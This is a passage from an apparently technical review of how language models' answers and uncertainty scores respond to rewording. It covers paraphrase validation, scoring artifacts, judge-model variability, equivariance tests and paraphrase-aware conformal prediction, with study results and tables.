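The double bars denote size. If the change in state alters each token's score by at most 0.1, each token's log probability changes by at most 0.2, so the divergence is at most 0.2 nats.

The ideal state is also unknown, so the next step is to guess how it differs from the ordinary one. For questions about a supplied text, the researchers propose three features: relying on the text, understanding it and being honest. To find the honesty feature, for example, they compared the model's internal activity when they told it to "be honest" and when they told it to "be a liar". They then combined the three features, using up to 256 labelled examples to fit the weights.

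The resulting score had the highest AUROC in four of nine combinations of model and question set. But the researchers chose the weights to predict correct answers and then tested how well the score predicted them. Its success is therefore weak evidence that an ideally prompted model is close to the truth, or that the score measures the distance to it.

A prompt also can't bring out an ability the model lacks. If the model never learned a fact and the prompt doesn't supply it, the ideally prompted model will lack it too, and the gap between the model with and without the ideal prompt could be small. This is less of a worry when the answer is in the supplied text than when the model has to recall it.

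Unlike a count of keywords, this version of the truth can change with the wording of a question, because the ideally prompted model still receives the question as the user typed it. Li and colleagues' key assumption would hold only if the ideal prompt also removed the effect of phrasing on the model's output.

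## Separating a change of wording from a change of meaning

A rewording test is fair only if the rewordings keep the question's meaning. Suppose the true answer probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and a perfect model answers five rewordings of a question. If one rewording changes the question so that the other answer becomes right, the model's probabilities will correctly flip to 0.01 and 0.99. The expected pairwise divergence over the five is then 1.44 nats, more than twice that of model B, even though model B was wrong on half of its wordings.

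Scoring can create differences too. If a model answers "50 years" to one wording of a question and "fifty years" to another, the answers mean the same thing, but software that compares strings will record a change.

### Checking that two questions mean the same

The check that takes the least compute is to compare the two questions' embeddings. This can miss a change of meaning when the questions share nearly all their words, as with "Which of these drugs are safe in pregnancy?" and "Which of these drugs are unsafe in pregnancy?" Other checks use an entailment model to test whether each question implies the other, or ask a language model or a person whether the two questions mean the same thing.

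Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, combined several of these. GPT-4.1-mini wrote paraphrases of questions from four sets, and the researchers dropped any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They kept the others only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that the paraphrase asked the same thing as the original and an entailment model found that each implied the other. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K and 98.0% from TruthfulQA, with the other two sets in between.

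These checks have weaknesses. The same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, and the entailment model was trained on MNLI, from which earlier models had learned the word-overlap shortcut. Even if people would reject only 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases, and the bad ones are spread at random, 47% of sets of eight would contain at least one. A measure that one bad paraphrase can change is therefore much less reliable than a majority vote.

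For GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues repeated the test and required a second judge to approve each paraphrase too. Adding GPT-5 cut the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.44 to 7.30, while adding GPT-5.4-mini cut it to 4.37, so the judges differed widely in what they counted as the same question. The table shows how often the majority result over the paraphrases differed from the result on the original wording.

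| Model tested | GPT-4.1-mini as only judge | With GPT-5.4-mini | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 2.18% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 2.67% | 1.98% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 13.68% | 12.62% | 13.10% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 17.70% | 19.15% | 18.78% |

About half of GPT-4.1-mini's apparent instability disappeared when GPT-5 checked the paraphrases more strictly. Faghih and colleagues conclude that stricter checks leave their findings unchanged, but this is true only for the weaker models. The numbers are small, roughly 26 questions compared with 13, but the pattern makes sense. A good model makes few mistakes of its own, and when a paraphrase accidentally changes a question's meaning, it correctly changes its answer. Bad paraphrases can therefore account for a larger share of its apparent instability.

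*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser standard. A rewording passes if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and keeps the information needed to find it, and 99.8% of the cases checked passed. This standard is suitable for measuring accuracy, but a score that compares probabilities needs a stricter one. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is home to the Louvre?" have the same answer, but a model could reasonably be surer of one than the other.

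### Does the scoring create the differences?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity researchers report comes from how they score answers. They put questions from six sets into 12 instruction templates and tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The templates changed the instructions and the option labels, but not the questions.

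They scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method compares the probabilities a model gives the options in multiple-choice questions, and uses fixed rules to match the model's text against a reference answer in open questions. They also asked a judge model whether the model's written answer meant the same as the reference.

With conventional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The average rank correlation between templates for four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, so the models' ranking was largely the same across templates. On a set of maths problems, where conventional scoring already treated equivalent expressions as the same, the two methods were about equally stable.

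This is strong evidence that crude scoring exaggerates sensitivity, at least for average accuracy. The ranking was less stable on the harder GPQA questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found a related problem in the wording of answer options. They trained one model on English text and another on its Spanish translation, then tested each in its own language. The English model led by 5.3 points on easy science questions when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave the options, but the two models scored 33.1% and 33.2% when they wrote their own answers. Such gaps fell below one point when the researchers gave every option several phrasings and counted only the most probable phrasing of each.

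Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, for example if a new template turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the result was the same under every template, which they take as a sign that templates matter little. The other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, and among GPQA questions that share was 48%.

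Faghih and colleagues give stronger evidence of such changes, because they reworded the questions themselves. They ran 13 models with greedy decoding, which removes most of the randomness from the answers. For the two factual sets, they accepted a verdict only if at least three of four judge models agreed. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points under paraphrase. But when Qwen3 1.7B was tested on TruthfulQA, the majority verdict over the paraphrases differed from the original verdict on 23% of questions, although accuracy was 16.9% by either measure.

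Some of these changes were to or from "not attempted", a third possible verdict besides right and wrong. On SimpleQA, the same model answered only about 1% of questions correctly, but its verdict changed on 22%, so nearly all of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. On the maths sets, which had only two verdicts, the share of questions where the verdict changed ranged from 3% for GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K to 23% for the smallest Qwen3 model on a harder set.

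Some newer models are also sensitive to rewording. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy by up to 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Typing errors and similar damage to words lowered it more, by 6.49 and 9.32 points. They suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may make questions easier by standardising the language. They ran each test only once, so some of the drop for GPT-5 may be variation between runs.

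Judge models can themselves be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges two equivalent instructions, worded differently, for choosing the better of two responses. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both instructions for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the same problem. *JudgeSense* (2026) adds that a judge may give different verdicts even when the instruction is identical, so researchers should measure that noise separately.

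Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than choosing between two responses. In Hua and colleagues' check, the judge agreed closely with people overall, though less closely on questions about stories. Their case against crude scoring therefore holds, but it doesn't account for the changes on individual questions, which a stability score measures.

It does raise a problem for ESI, which doesn't group answers by meaning. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a patient's record and recommends what to do next.

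| Recommendation | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent review | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Immediate escalation | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Routine follow-up | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The Hellinger distance between the two columns is 0.23. The first two recommendations have a combined probability of 0.60 under both wordings, so if they mean the same thing, merging them reduces the distance to zero. The short answers in ESI's tests limit this problem but don't remove it.

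### Testing whether answers change when they should

Even with faithful paraphrases and good scoring, a model that always gives the same probabilities, whatever the question, would pass every rewording test. The Pythia models came close to this, since their probabilities were nearly even. A rewording test therefore needs to be paired with an equivariance test, in which the evidence changes and the answer should change too.

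Dixon ran both tests on GPT-4.1-mini and a model that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini. Each scenario gave evidence about which of three states was true. Dixon generated the scenarios from known rules, so the exact probability of each state was available for comparison. Dixon used a formula fitted on other scenarios to convert the models' probabilities for their possible replies into estimates of each state's probability.

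Dixon ran the stability test twice on each of 24 scenarios. An estimate passed if its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the estimate for the original prompt stayed within a margin set in advance. For the contradiction test, Dixon used 12 scenarios, also run twice, and replaced one piece of evidence with a contradictory one.

| Change to the prompt | Desired result | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.0-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
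| Paraphrase | stays within the margin | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence moved ahead of the definitions of the states | stays within the margin | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| One piece of evidence contradicted | moves in the right direction | 95.8% | 100% |

Moving the evidence did not change its content, so the right probabilities stayed the same, but the estimates failed far more often than under paraphrase. A test that used only paraphrases would have missed these failures. With only 24 different scenarios, even observing no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 12%.

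The models clearly used the evidence. Removing it increased the divergence of their estimates from the exact probabilities by 0.173 and 0.200. Contradicting it changed the probabilities of their replies more than three times as much as adding an irrelevant administrative sentence did.

But the contradiction test was fairly easy, because Dixon chose the replacement that would change the correct probabilities most. A model could pass it and still miss smaller changes. Removing the prior, the probability of each state before any evidence, had no clear average effect. Correct reasoning depends on the prior, so the models may have made little use of it, although this part of the study was also small.

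The stability of the estimates depends on the fitted formula as well as the model. The irrelevant sentence changed the reply probabilities more for GPT-4.0-mini than for GPT-4.1-mini, but changed the final estimates less. A formula that pushed every estimate towards the same values would make any model look stable.

An estimate can pass both tests and still be inaccurate. In the main experiment, Dixon ran each prompt five times, and over 98% of the squared error remained after averaging the five results, because the models gave similar answers with similar errors each time.

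Most work on rewording has no equivalent of the contradiction test. Li and colleagues swapped words for antonyms, but they measured how well ESI then predicted errors, not whether the model's answers changed as they should. Researchers could add a simple version by changing one fact in each question and checking that the answer changes to match.

### Conformal prediction with paraphrases

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. None of the scores so far can give this guarantee.

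The method uses questions with known answers, called calibration questions. For each, it computes a score that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability, such as 1 minus that probability. With 19 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. If this is 0.85, the set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. Options with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 would give a set of two.

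The guarantee assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the other 19. The score of its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being at or below the cut-off. This holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets. The 90% is an average over all questions, so coverage can be lower for a particular subject or type of question.

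In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) compute the score from six paraphrases of each question, written by a language model. A small neural network, the proxy, uses the model's internal activity on each paraphrase to give every option a probability. An option's score is usually 1 minus that probability, averaged over the six paraphrases. A stricter version takes the largest value instead. For example, with three paraphrases, if the right answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, its score would be 0.4 using the average and 0.9 using the largest value.

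The coverage guarantee holds even when some paraphrases change the meaning, as long as the calibration questions and the new questions go through the same steps. These paraphrases raise the scores in both groups, which makes the prediction sets larger but doesn't reduce coverage. ESI has no such protection.

The guarantee can fail if only the new questions are reworded, for example because users phrase questions differently from the people who wrote the calibration set. The new scores then come from a different source than the calibration scores, and the counting argument no longer applies. Xin and colleagues show that the guarantee survives if paraphrasing a reworded question gives the same distribution of paraphrases as paraphrasing the original. This is a strong condition, because a paraphrasing model probably keeps some features of the wording it receives.

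Xin and colleagues also prove a version for cases where the two distributions nearly match. If the distributions differ by ε on average, measured as the largest gap in the probability they give to any group of paraphrases, coverage changes by at most ε times the number of paraphrases. With six paraphrases, this bound limits the loss to one percentage point only if ε is below about 0.0017. They acknowledge they haven't shown that their own system meets either condition.

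They tested the problem on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters by rewording only the new questions. Averaged over three runs, coverage on the five general question sets ranged from 85.5% on MMLU to 93.1% on a set about summaries. In their main results, coverage on MMLU was 92.1%, so it seems to vary considerably between versions of the experiment.

The shortfall on MMLU could come from the model's sensitivity to wording or from rewordings that changed the question. The automatic checks can't distinguish these causes. They mainly required a rewording to differ from the original and end in a question mark. A second attempt had to fit into 20 words, which could remove details. Xin and colleagues measured the similarity of paraphrases on three question sets, but didn't have people check the paraphrases.

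Most of the improvement in set size came from the proxy. When only the new questions were reworded, the average set had 2.89 options with the model's own probabilities and 1.37 with a proxy trained without paraphrases. Adding paraphrases to the proxy's training data brought the size to 1.36, and averaging over six paraphrases brought it to 1.33.

Averaging with the same proxy made the sets steadier, with 16% fewer options entering or leaving a set after rewording. But averaging the model's own probabilities, without a proxy, increased the number of these changes by 62%.

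Running the full method takes 22.7 to 83.4 times as long as asking the model once, mostly because writing the paraphrases takes time. A developer who mainly wants smaller sets could get nearly all of the benefit from the proxy alone.
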